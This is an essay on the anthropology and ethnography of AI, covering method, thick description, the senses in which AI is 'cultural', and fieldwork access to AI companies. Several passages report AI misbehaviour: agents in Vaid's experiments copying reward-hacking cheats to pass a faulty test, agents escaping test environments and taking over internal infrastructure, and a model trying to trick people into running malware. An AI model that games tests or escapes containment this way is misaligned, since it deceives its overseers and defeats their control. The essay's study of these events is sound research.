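# The anthropology of AI and what ethnography adds to accounts of AI risk

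## What ethnography is and how it came to be used on AI

The anthropology of AI is the study of artificial intelligence through the people who build, test, use and worry about it. Its main method is ethnography, in which researchers spend a long time in close contact with a group to explain how it lives or works. The written account that results is also called an ethnography. Many of the researchers are anthropologists. Others work in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and who gets to make them.

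Ethnography developed in places like the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea, where Bronislaw Malinowski worked in the 1910s. He wanted to grasp "the native's point of view", and Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, thinks the phrase applies as well to middle-class managers in a German town as to South Sea islanders. The British scholars before Malinowski had compared whole societies from their desks, using the reports of missionaries and traders. Someone who knows the AI companies only from their blog posts and policy documents is in roughly the same position.

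### Living with the people one studies

Participant observation, the core of ethnography, means watching a group's activities while taking some part in them. The researcher lives or works with the group, learns its language or jargon, helps with the chores people trust her to do, asks questions and takes notes. Howell admits that the practice has no firm centre and rests on a paradox, since nobody can participate fully in a way of life and stand back from it at the same time. Everyone also knows that the researcher will leave after a year or two.

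Ethnographers work from field notes, the dated record that a researcher writes during and just after observation. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) prints a sample from the Salk Institute, a biology research centre in California where Bruno Latour spent twenty-one months, working part-time as a technician. Five minutes into the extract, a scientist whom the book calls John shouts from his office to ask whether any clinical group has reported a certain substance in tumour cells. Spencer shouts back that a conference abstract presented it as a well-known fact. John asks what the evidence was, and Spencer is unsure whether anyone tested it directly. Less than a minute after his first question, John suggests trying it in the following Monday's bioassay. A published paper probably wouldn't mention this exchange, and neither man would be likely to recall it if an interviewer asked him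 a year later how his group chooses its experiments.

Surveys fix their questions before anyone answers, so their answers can be compared across thousands of people. An ethnographer gives up that comparability to find out which questions matter to the group. A researcher who gets a questionnaire on the chance of an AI catastrophe can fill in a number, but the number won't show how she arrived at it or whether it changes anything she does at work.

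Ethnographers do many interviews, but Howell objects to relying on them alone because what people say they do often differs from what they do, and only someone who stays can see the difference. She holds that nothing replaces months of informed "hanging around". Yet when she studied transnational adoption in Norway, there was no community to settle in, so she drew on interviews with social workers, officials and parents, legal documents, and journeys with families to Korea and Ethiopia. AI research is scattered in much the same way, so much of the fieldwork on it is bound to look more like her adoption study than like her eighteen months with hunter-gatherers in the Malaysian rainforest.

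Ethnographers are harder to distinguish from good journalists, and Howell worries about this because tight funding has made fieldwork shorter. The difference is mostly the time they spend in the field, but they also pay attention to different things. A reporter usually goes in for a story, whereas Malinowski told fieldworkers to record the drab and ordinary as seriously as the astonishing. Journalists may have an advantage in what they publish. Latour and Woolgar changed names and dates in most of their book and used only anecdotes they judged unlikely to cause social or political repercussions. This was considerate to their hosts, but the anecdotes they left out might be the most useful ones for a reader interested in danger.

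All of this relies on one person's attention, with whatever biases that person has. Ethnographers respond with reflexivity, which means stating and examining how the researcher's own position shaped what she saw and concluded. Howell asks fieldworkers to examine the "pre-understanding" they bring, above all when they study people close to home. When the subject is AI, a sociologist who thinks that talk of machines outsmarting humanity is marketing and a volunteer who has lost sleep over the prospect would take different notes in the same office. Neither has to give up their view, but the reader needs to know what it is.

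Latour and Woolgar use "reflexivity" in a further sense, which Havstad (2020) examines at length in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*. For them, it is the realisation that people who observe scientists use methods much like the scientists' own. Both have to make an orderly account of a mass of disordered observations. Any doubts an ethnographer raises about how a laboratory arrives at its facts therefore apply to the ethnography as well.

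### Winks, twitches and sheep

An ethnographer has to record what people do, what it means to them, and the setting that gives it that meaning. This is usually called thick description. Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with an example that anthropologists have repeated ever since.

Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they share and without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy clumsily parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and he may have rehearsed it at home in front of a mirror. The thin description is the same in every case, including the rehearsal: a boy contracts his right eyelids. The thick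 description differs each time because it includes what the boy meant by the movement, if anything, and anyone who wants to predict what will happen next needs it.

Geertz's own case is messier, and I think any reader of it would say more convincing.

In 1968, in the highlands of central Morocco, Clifford Geertz recorded the story of a Jewish trader named Cohen, whom robbers had attacked in 1912. An old trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of his stolen goods. With an allied Berber sheikh and some armed men, he seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, negotiated his damages in sheep, and started home with them. The French, who had abolished the pact, took Cohen for a spy of the rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep. Cohen and the Berbers saw the sheep as lawful compensation, while the French thought them suspicious, and an accurate count of the sheep would not resolve that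 disagreement. Geertz acknowledges that an anthropologist's data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions", and he recorded this story fifty-six years after the events.

The same problem can arise with a ticked box. Suppose an engineer at an AI company approves a safety review before a release, and the log records her name, the time and the tick. She may have read the evidence and found it convincing. Or everyone in the building may know that the decision was really made in a meeting the week before and that her tick is a formality. The log would be identical in both cases, but whether the review protects anybody depends on which is true.

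In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) applies thick description to the design of AI systems. She argues that human values emerge from collective practice, and that something is lost when developers treat them as targets to optimise. An engineer could fairly reply that a system has to optimise something, and the argument alone does not provide a better target.

### From laboratories to AI

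In the mid-1970s a few researchers began to do fieldwork among scientists. Latour and Woolgar complained that existing studies of science covered citations, funding and growth rates but left daily laboratory work as mysterious as before. Latour was at the Salk Institute from October 1975 to August 1977. Michael Lynch studied a neurosciences laboratory in 1975 and 1976, and Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year from October 1976 at a government-financed research centre in Berkeley. Sharon Traweek later did fieldwork among particle physicists in California and Japan. Havstad points out that each study in this tradition concerns one place at one time, yet STS scholars routinely cite such studies as evidence about science in general. The same difficulty applies to studies of AI companies.

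Knorr Cetina later developed the idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the shared practices by which a community of experts produces knowledge and decides what counts as known. She based it on fieldwork in molecular biology and high-energy physics, and was less interested in particular findings than in the "machineries" behind them, the instruments, methods and approaches a field relies on. Kruse and Silvast point out in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* that a different machinery would have produced different knowledge. This does not make the knowledge false, but it means that two groups of experts may disagree because they accept different things as evidence. More data of a kind that only one side accepts will not settle such a disagreement. Kruse has used the concept to follow forensic evidence through the criminal justice system, and Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have applied it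 to AI safety.

Fieldwork on AI dates from the 1980s, when Lucy Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier's automated help system. Diana Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* is about the designers of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. In the 1990s, Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, some of whom regarded the creatures in their simulations as alive. In a 2017 article, Nick Seaver proposed studying online ranking and recommendation algorithms as culture.

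The literature has grown quickly since 2023, though the evidence for this comes more from signs than from counts. Sahana Udupa and Peter Hervik have introduced a *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence*. *The magic of AI* (2026), an introduction in the journal *Anthropological Theory*, calls for a new conceptual framework for the subject. Perhaps the best single guide is Jennifer Cearns's encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence*, from August 2026. Sixteen of the seventy-odd works in her bibliography date from 2023 or later.

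Cearns divides the field into three parts. The first covers the assumptions about intelligence and rationality that designers build into AI. The second covers how people make sense of AI, often through ideas they already have about magic, religion or persons; an Uber driver who gets a good customer may feel "blessed by the algorithm". The third covers social effects such as biased policing, badly paid data labelling and automated welfare decisions. Cearns compares prediction software with divination, for example. A British local authority used machine learning to build risk profiles of children from data about their parents, and people disputed whether the profiles should inform social workers' judgement or replace it. Cearns argues that such a profile, like a diviner's verdict, turns uncertainty into a provisional answer through an opaque process that needs specialist interpreters. The comparison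 helps explain why people defer to the software, but it doesn't address how often the software is right.

She does not mention human extinction in her survey, or the researchers who work to prevent it. She mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, once, as a promise that may prolong an old habit of using "intelligence" to justify domination. Anthropology News has compiled a list of articles on AI from the past decade of anthropology journals. Their subjects include robot memorials, chatbot shamans and disputes over authorship, and no title mentions catastrophe or safety.

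### How the AI safety community describes risk

Those subjects belong to a different literature. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety community consists of the linked researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including existential harm. Some of its members work in universities, charities or government institutes. Others work inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fieldworker can therefore find people who fear the technology working alongside people who build it, and some people who do both.

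They usually describe danger through a technical account of AI risk, which locates danger in what a model can do or tends to do and measures it by testing the model. The account starts with a threat, such as someone with little training using a model to break into a hospital's computers. It then identifies the capability that would make the threat real, here the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. For other threats, the worry is a tendency, such as ignoring limits that the user has set. Testers then run an evaluation, a structured test of that capability or tendency. They might set the model to work on a practice network with planted flaws and record how far it gets. If it gets too far, the developer adds a safeguard, perhaps a filter that blocks such requests, or offers the model only to customers it has vetted.

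In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) review the evidence for accounts of this kind with the help of more than 100 experts. They recommend layering several practices, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says include threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. The strengths of this approach are that another team can repeat a test, a regulator can attach a threshold to it, and nobody has to trust the company's good intentions. A known weakness, described in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A reassuring result may therefore show little beyond how the model behaves under test.

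That weakness alone doesn't justify ethnography, since a better test might fix it. The argument has to start from the people around the test. Somebody chose the threat and decided how hard to push the model. Somebody else reads the result, perhaps days before a planned release, and may not have the standing to delay it. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage such risks as their models improve. Whether staff work as the documents describe is the sort of thing Howell would expect to learn only by staying among them. A sceptic can answer that what happens in the office doesn't change whether a model is dangerous, and that an anthropologist's observations won't make it safer. What can time spent among people show about AI risk that tests of models cannot?

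## Deciding in what sense AI is a cultural object

What time spent among people can show about AI depends on what the researcher takes AI to be. Anthropologists often say that it is cultural, and engineers often answer that this is either obvious or beside the point. Part of the trouble is that the claim has at least five meanings, and some of them can be true while others are false:

1. The people who build an AI system put their own assumptions into it.
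2. "AI" is a category, and people do work to keep it in use.
3. People interpret AI with the help of ideas they already have.
4. Language models pass on human culture, because they learn from what people have written.
5. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, pick up habits from one another.

A researcher who studies "the culture of AI" without choosing among these senses can easily collect evidence about one and draw conclusions about another. For example, interviews with users reveal little about what the designers assumed.

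### What the builders take for granted

Diana Forsythe did her fieldwork in academic laboratories that built expert systems. The builders, known as knowledge engineers, interviewed a specialist and turned her answers into rules that a program could apply. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Roy contrasts their idea of knowledge with a social scientist's. The engineers thought knowledge hardly needed defining and saw it as what experts had and novices lacked. They assumed that it was held in the expert's head in something like the form of rules, that she could report it when asked, and that one expert could usually stand for a whole field. Social scientists tend to think that much of what experts know is tacit, and that some of it lies in the organisation around them, so interviews alone will miss it.

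Suppose a hospital consultant explains how she diagnoses infections to an engineer who is writing a program to do the same. She lists symptoms and test results but doesn't mention that she distrusts results from one ward, because she has never had to put it into words. The finished program treats every result as reliable.

Expert systems that did well on familiar cases could fail badly on a case just outside their rules, a well-known fault that their builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff." Forsythe argued that the builders' tacit assumptions were partly to blame, though the builders saw the problem as purely technical. She had noticed that they regularly left out parts of their own work when they described it, and she connected this habit with what their programs lacked. Her claim is more useful than the general claim that technology has values, because it gives a reason to expect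 failures in some places and not others.

Roy reasonably objects that the engineers' software accepted only formal rules, so the tool may have narrowed their idea of knowledge, rather than their idea of knowledge narrowing the tool. Elsewhere in AI, researchers were writing openly that any way of representing knowledge commits its user to a view of the world and leaves things out. Fieldwork in expert-system laboratories can't by itself distinguish between the two explanations. That would require comparing engineers who use different tools, or following the same engineers as they switch tools.

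For Forsythe, people's assumptions end up in a program, but the program remains a separate thing. Seaver, in *Algorithms as culture*, drops the separation. He objects to speaking of algorithms "in" culture, as though culture were their surroundings, and proposes to study them *as* culture, as part of what people mean and do. He had done fieldwork among people who build music recommendation systems. According to Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, these people used the word "algorithm" more vaguely than a textbook does, and it could refer to various properties of the whole system.

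Seaver explains the idea with a dating website in Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018). A user changes her behaviour to suit her theory of how the site matches people. The theory is wrong, but the site responds to behaviour, so her matches may change anyway, and the engineers then have to allow for users who behave as she does. Her mistake becomes a small part of how the site works. The engineers have a larger influence because they choose one method over another, decide how to represent the data and sometimes implement the method incorrectly.

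To find out how engineers thought about those decisions, Seaver asked them to explain basic techniques that he already understood, because people use comparisons when they teach. The engineers compared their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing. These comparisons matter only if they affect decisions. For example, an engineer who sees her work as policing might block an odd pattern of use that one who sees it as gardening would allow, but a fieldworker needs to see this happen before claiming that it does.

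Seaver also holds that there is no concrete place to point to and say "that is the real algorithm". This describes a news feed that many teams keep revising better than it describes a language model, whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) are a file that people can copy, freeze and test.

### "AI" as a thing

Lucy Suchman, whose early work on the photocopier helped to start this field, asks a different question. People disagree about almost everything to do with AI, so why does nobody disagree that there is such a thing? The argument of Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, together with some lines that Downes quotes from the same article, comes to this:

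1. "AI" is a label for a range of techniques, at present mostly ones that extract statistical correlations from large datasets.
2. The word suggests one specific thing but escapes definition. Journalists, officials and the public, unsure what it refers to, assume that somebody else knows.
3. This "strategic vagueness" serves the people who promote the techniques, and the impression of a stable thing makes further investment easier.
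4. A controversy about what "it" will do takes for granted that it exists and that it acts.
5. Critics who join the controversy without questioning the category therefore risk strengthening it.

The framework that the White House drew up in the summer of 2026 for testing AI models before release illustrates the second premise. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that it covered models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", and that neither term had a clear definition. It also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among the remaining models, whoever interprets the two terms decides which ones the government examines.

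Scholars help to maintain the category too. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Nafus (2026) counted the items on AI at the Seattle meeting of 4S, the main society for science and technology studies. Going mostly by titles, she found 329 out of 1,389, or 24 per cent. She admits that the count treats AI as one thing. She worries that AI crowds out other subjects, since a quarter of the field's effort went to a topic that funders and universities had already declared important.

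The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a strong version of the first premise: protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and face matching are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and lumping them together is part of the marketing. That is fair for her examples, but it describes the leading language models badly. The same issue of Transformer reported that Anthropic had made its Fable 5 model less likely to refuse questions about biology, and that a journalist was trying out the same model as a replacement for her editor. "AI" may be too loose a word for research, but "large language model" is much more definite, and one such model does work that once needed many programs.

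The fourth premise is the weakest. Controversy can end a category as well as sustain it. Chemists argued for decades about the properties of phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off, and then abandoned the concept. Whether a particular dispute has strengthened the category "AI" is a historical question. Answering it would require evidence from funding calls, legal definitions, job titles and sales material that the term brought in money or authority that a plainer description would not have.

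### Robot funerals and lucky passengers

In early 2018, the priest Ōi Bungen held a memorial service for 109 robot dogs at a rural Buddhist temple in Japan. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the robots lined up on a three-tiered altar under white linen, in front of about fifty people. The priest chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits.

White and Katsuno found that the question of whether the dogs had been alive fit the owners' attitude badly. The owners knew that a robot is a machine, but they treated it with an amusement that allowed it to be both "artificial" and "living". Engineers had designed for this by aiming at a "sense of life", *seimeikan* in Japanese. When Daniel White tried to reason it through, Ōi told him, loudly and with a raised finger, that thinking was stupid and that he should feel. A survey with boxes for "alive"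 and "not alive" would have recorded a belief that the owners might not hold.

Cearns thinks the service shows that people can see agency, the capacity to change the world, as spread across robots and spirits as well as humans. That is a reasonable account of the ritual, but the owners' care is evidence about the owners and doesn't show what the robots could do.

In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Beth Singler (2020) used only text to study how people interpret AI. She analysed tweets containing the title phrase, including one from a passenger who had an empty row to herself on a long-haul flight. People also use the phrase to describe luck with social media feeds and offers of gig work. Singler finds people speaking of AI as a divinity in new religious movements such as the Turing Church and among transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology and are often firmly atheist.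 Not all of the borrowing from religion is deliberate.

Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads the article as an argument that such language disproves the theory of disenchantment, the idea that modern life has driven out magic. Tweets seem to be weak evidence for that. The passenger may have briefly felt something like gratitude to a higher power, or she may have been joking, and the words would be the same. This is Geertz's problem of telling a wink from a twitch, and White and Katsuno were better placed to deal with it because they could watch people's faces.

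Researchers studying risk need to know how people's interpretations of a system change what they do. A driver who calls her good jobs a blessing might be less inclined to ask the company how it assigns them. Or she might mean the phrase as a joke and complain every week. Watching how she responds to bad jobs over a few weeks would be a better way to tell than reading her tweets or interviewing her.

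### What models pass on

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many strangers know. For example, someone who asks a language model for a letter of condolence benefits from the many such letters that strangers have written.

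On this view, the questions are whose writing the model learned from, what it leaves out or makes more uniform, and what happens to the conventions of condolence once many people use the same model. To answer them, a researcher would compare the model's output with what known groups of people write, and then study what users do with that output. Fieldwork helps mainly with studying the users.

Farrell and his colleagues are right about where much of a model's ability comes from, but their contrast between cultural technologies and agents now looks too sharp. A bureaucracy is a cultural technology that also takes actions, some of them terrible. And a model that learns from human writing isn't confined to repeating it, just as mathematicians aren't confined to repeating the work they start from. Transformer reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved or made substantial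 progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Whether agents pass things to each other is easier to test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so that any correct program would fail it. The instructions told the agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. In some experiments the agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected". These are the main results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

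| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team file with only honest work in it | 4% |
| A team file with a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Unmarked code from six neighbours, none of them cheating | 2% |
| Unmarked code from six neighbours, at least one cheating | 44% |

The last two rows come from networks of 256 agents, and Vaid planted a single cheater in each. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 per cent.

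Agents also cheated without any example to copy. In teams whose file was still empty, a third of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Seaver was therefore still partly right, because although the weights were a fixed file, which he might not have expected, the model's behavior depended heavily on a sentence someone had written in its instructions.

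The total of 20,111 agents needs some caution because each "agent" is one session of a model, and about four-fifths of the sessions used gpt-5.6-luna. Other models differed a good deal. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. A safety case for one model therefore can't use rates measured on another.

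This comes close to culture if culture only requires that individuals learn behaviour from one another, the standard that biologists often apply to chimpanzees and songbirds. Geertz would also require the behaviour to have a shared meaning. A twitch that spread around a classroom would still be a twitch, not a wink, unless the children shared a meaning for it.

Some of Vaid's results do look like evidence of meaning, because the same act apparently counted as something different depending on how the group had judged it. With the code held constant, the odds of copying a cheat were about 22 times as high when the file marked it "accepted" as when the file marked it "rejected", recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, or gave no mark. Vaid also measured a pattern of activity in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, that was associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale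 where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unmarked one 0.35.

But most agents copied a cheat even when the file marked it "rejected", and Vaid accepts that the file may only have supplied a method that worked when every honest attempt failed. The habit was also short-lived, whereas human customs usually outlast the people who practise them. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

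"Social transmission" is probably the better term for what Vaid found, at least until someone shows that such a habit spreads to newcomers and lasts. The agents very likely learned whatever "accepted" meant to them from human writing, so this example of the fifth sense also involves the fourth. The choice of term affects method more than danger. Someone who calls it culture may be tempted to interview the agents, but Vaid warns that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Changing one line of the file and rerunning the task gives better evidence.

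### "Escape" or "leak"

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that an OpenAI model had "escaped" its containment, and that this should scare everyone. The Washington Post's editorial board preferred "lab leak" because it thought "escape" suggested "an actor that wanted out and schemed past its keepers", whereas "leak" made the keepers responsible. Transformer quotes both, and later in the same issue writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 "reportedly also escaped onto the internet".

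In terms of the category "AI", the dispute is about who did it. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, find that influential commentators often ascribe agency to AI and so obscure the people who develop it. This is close to the Post's complaint, but it doesn't fit Murphy very well. He used "escaped" and then criticised OpenAI for being flippant and President Trump for protecting the industry from regulation. The word needn't excuse the company, since people do blame the zoo when a tiger escapes. A researcher would therefore have to check what each speaker goes on to demand.

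The words "leak" and "escape" suggest different repairs. Engineers would mend the container after a leak and might do the same after an escape, but after an escape they would also want to know why the model used the gap. Meta's model got into another company after an outside evaluator reportedly set up the test environment incorrectly. "Leak" describes the faulty setup well but leaves out what the model did once the way was open. Neither word fits the case of Claude Mythos 5, which tried to trick real people into running malicious software, because the British government's testers had already given it internet access.

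People also hear different things in the same word. In *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni (2026) argue that terms such as "agent" and "hallucination" carry a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one at the same time. "Escape", which their abstract doesn't list, works the same way. Security engineers have long used it for any code that gets outside its confined environment, whatever the cause, but many other people will think of a prisoner. "Lab leak" also has a history, in the argument over the origin of Covid-19. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" took the biological comparison further, likening the systems to life-like forms that could become "digital infections". A study of interpretation would examine which of these meanings people at the companies use among themselves, and whether it changes how fast anyone shuts a test down.

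Someone following Forsythe would ignore the words and ask why the testers believed that the environment was closed. Had anyone checked, or had each team assumed that another team had? The fourth sense suggests an odder possibility, that a model might behave like the machine in a story because it has learned the story. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and stories about machines that turn on their makers go back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* of 1920. To test this possibility, researchers would have to vary the training text or the framing of the task and compare what the model does, rather than just find a transcript that sounds like science fiction.

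A researcher who treats AI as a cultural object in the fifth sense would look at the agents' logs. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken over part of its internal infrastructure and set up a message board to communicate. If one agent posted a way round a restriction and others then used it, that would be an example of Vaid's result outside the laboratory. If each agent found it separately, there was no transmission, even if their behaviour looked alike.

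An ethnographer's safest course is to use both words only when quoting others, and otherwise to state which system connected to what, through which opening, and who had set it up.

### Does it matter for danger?

A safety researcher could accept that AI is cultural in all five senses without changing their view of its risks. Calling a model cultural doesn't affect whether it can break into a hospital's computers, because that depends on the model and the computers.

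This objection mostly succeeds against the study of interpretation. Nobody could learn what a robot dog can do by studying the temple. The study of the category doesn't measure capability either, though it can show why people test some systems and not others. Forsythe's work is harder to dismiss, because she connected what the builders left out to a way their systems failed.

The objection is weakest against Vaid. An evaluation of gpt-5.6-luna on its own would have found little cheating, but the same model nearly always cheated once its team's file contained an accepted cheat. Assessing how dangerous such agents are therefore requires testing them in teams. Vaid found this by testing models, without fieldwork, so the result supports the claim that AI is cultural much more than the claim that ethnographers are the right people to study it. But Vaid's method can't show how real workplaces are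 set up. A fieldworker could find out who in a company decides whether agents share a record, who writes the sentence about what gets accepted, and whether anyone reads the warnings.

Recent events have challenged Suchman's argument the most. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026), who is also a critic of the industry, says that agents that write software and take long series of actions make the critic's job more complex. In his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, he describes a backlash from people who deny that any such change has taken place, some of whom think that even acknowledging it feeds the hype. He disagrees with them. On a careful reading, Suchman might too, since she says plainly that she isn't denying the spread of the techniques.

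Her argument still helps identify vague uses of the word "autonomous", such as a testing regime for autonomous models when nobody has defined the term. It also draws attention to the people behind an apparently independent machine. When an agent works for ten hours without supervision, somebody has given it passwords and a budget and decided that nobody needs to watch, so "autonomous" describes that decision as well as the model.

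The argument can't show that the agent is unable to do the work or that it will do no harm. Its premises concern how a word came to seem to name a single thing, and they don't imply anything about what a given model will do in those ten hours. A critic who concludes from "AI is not one thing" that "there is nothing here that acts" has added a premise, and the agents in Vaid's experiments are evidence against that premise.

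## Choosing where to do fieldwork and getting in

Vaid's experiments did not establish who in a real company decides whether AI agents share a record of their work. To find out, a researcher needs access to a workplace where people make that decision. Few leading AI organisations admit outsiders for long, so she usually has to compromise between the best place to answer her question and the places that will admit her.

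### Six kinds of site

| Site | What a fieldworker can see | What stays hidden | A risk question it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | How staff read test results, argue about a release and treat warnings | Talks with the board and investors, and often the release decision itself | Do safety commitments change what the company releases? |
| Outside evaluator or government institute | How testers choose threats, push a model and word their findings | What the developer held back, and what it does with the result | How far can a reader trust an evaluation? |
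| The AI safety community's offices and forums | How people arrive at their estimates of danger and decide what to work on | Private funding decisions, and the views of people who left | Why do some risks get attention and others little? |
| Data-labelling firm | How workers turn vague instructions into labels | Often who the client is and what the labels are for | Where do errors in training data come from? |
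| Workplace that has adopted AI | Whether people check the output or have stopped looking | The model's design and its maker's tests | Does human oversight work in practice? |
| A public that lives with AI | Who bears the harm, who complains and how people adapt | How the system reaches its decisions | Which harms never reach an incident report? |

A single danger often involves several of these places. For example, a model might help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Fieldwork at the lab could show whether the people who tested for this had the standing to delay the release. Fieldwork at the hospital could show that nobody has installed a security update since the spring, because the one person who knew how has left. A researcher who can study only one site has to guess which has the weaker safeguards.

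Frontier labs are the wrong choice for many questions, though they attract most of the curiosity. Someone who wants to know whether people really supervise AI agents would learn more in an insurance office, where a clerk approves an agent's actions two hundred times a day, than at the company that designed the approval button. Such places can also be easier to enter. At a 2026 conference panel convened by Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza, one contributor described a doctoral project in which a multinational financial company shared its documents and let the researcher interview the main people behind two AI applications. Another team was spending two years studying a group of fourteen civil servants whose task is to bring AI into the Danish public sector. The team had some trouble getting access but found it harder to settle on a method.

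Data-labelling firms deserve more attention from people who worry about what models learn. For a 2020 study, Milagros Miceli and colleagues did several weeks of fieldwork at two such companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria. The labellers seldom decided for themselves what an ambiguous image meant, because their managers passed down the client's categories. A model's errors may therefore come from those categories rather than from the labellers' prejudices. Labellers can also lose their jobs if a researcher quotes them carelessly, whereas at a frontier lab the researcher is usually more vulnerable than her hosts.

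### Studying up

In 1972 the American anthropologist Laura Nader asked why her colleagues knew so much about the poor and so little about the people who ran banks, insurance companies and government agencies. She urged them to "study up", or study people more powerful than themselves. She thought citizens needed to know how such institutions worked, and that difficulty of access was a poor excuse because anthropologists had always had to persuade people to let them in. But she granted that powerful people are busy, scattered and often unwilling to be studied, and that anthropologists might have to rely on interviews and documents instead of participant observation.

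Unlike the Trobriand Islanders Malinowski studied, an AI company can challenge what an ethnographer publishes. It has lawyers and a press office, and it can cancel her badge halfway through her study. It also has reasons for secrecy. inkdroid (2018), a blog with notes on Seaver's article about studying algorithms, mentions competitors, people who would game the service if they knew how it worked, and the fear of bad press. AI companies can also argue that some of their secrets are dangerous. An ethnography should not include a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons, for example. But the restrictions that protect such a list can also hide an embarrassing meeting, and a researcher without access can't tell which one she is missing.

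An ethnographer who signs a non-disclosure agreement may learn things she can never publish, but if she refuses, people may tell her very little. The agreements that employees have signed matter just as much, because few people remember exactly what theirs cover, and a cautious engineer will keep quiet about far more than the contract forbids. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared, but anyone who interviewed former employees before then was talking to people who had a good deal of money at stake.

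A company may also insist on reading drafts before publication, in which case the researcher depends on it for what she can publish as well as what she can see.

### Ways round a closed door

In the 1980s, Hugh Gusterson studied scientists at a more tightly guarded site, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance, so he moved to the town and got to know the scientists through its churches, clubs and shared houses. He learned a great deal about how they lived with their work. He learned little about bomb design, but that wasn't the purpose of his research.

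Seaver gives similar advice about studying algorithms. He told Social Science Space that researchers should interview people in many positions, take part as much as the company permits, and look for neighbouring places such as hackathons and conferences, where outsiders can hear some of what is said inside companies. He recommended ethnographies of Freemasons and stage magicians as models, because those groups also hide knowledge on purpose. His own fieldwork was often dull, but after enough conference talks he began to notice which musicians the engineers used to demonstrate their systems. One kind of graph had Britney Spears at one end and Finnish black metal at the other, which showed him how its maker thought music varied. Someone studying AI evaluations could similarly notice which villains testers use in their scenarios.

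Seaver calls this approach scavenging, or collecting scraps of information wherever they turn up. He also advises researchers to record the "texture" of their access: who refused, who took three months to answer, which meeting ended when the visitor came in, and what the non-disclosure agreement covered. These details are weak evidence about the organisation, since an unanswered email may mean that the company has something to hide or that its press office is short-staffed.

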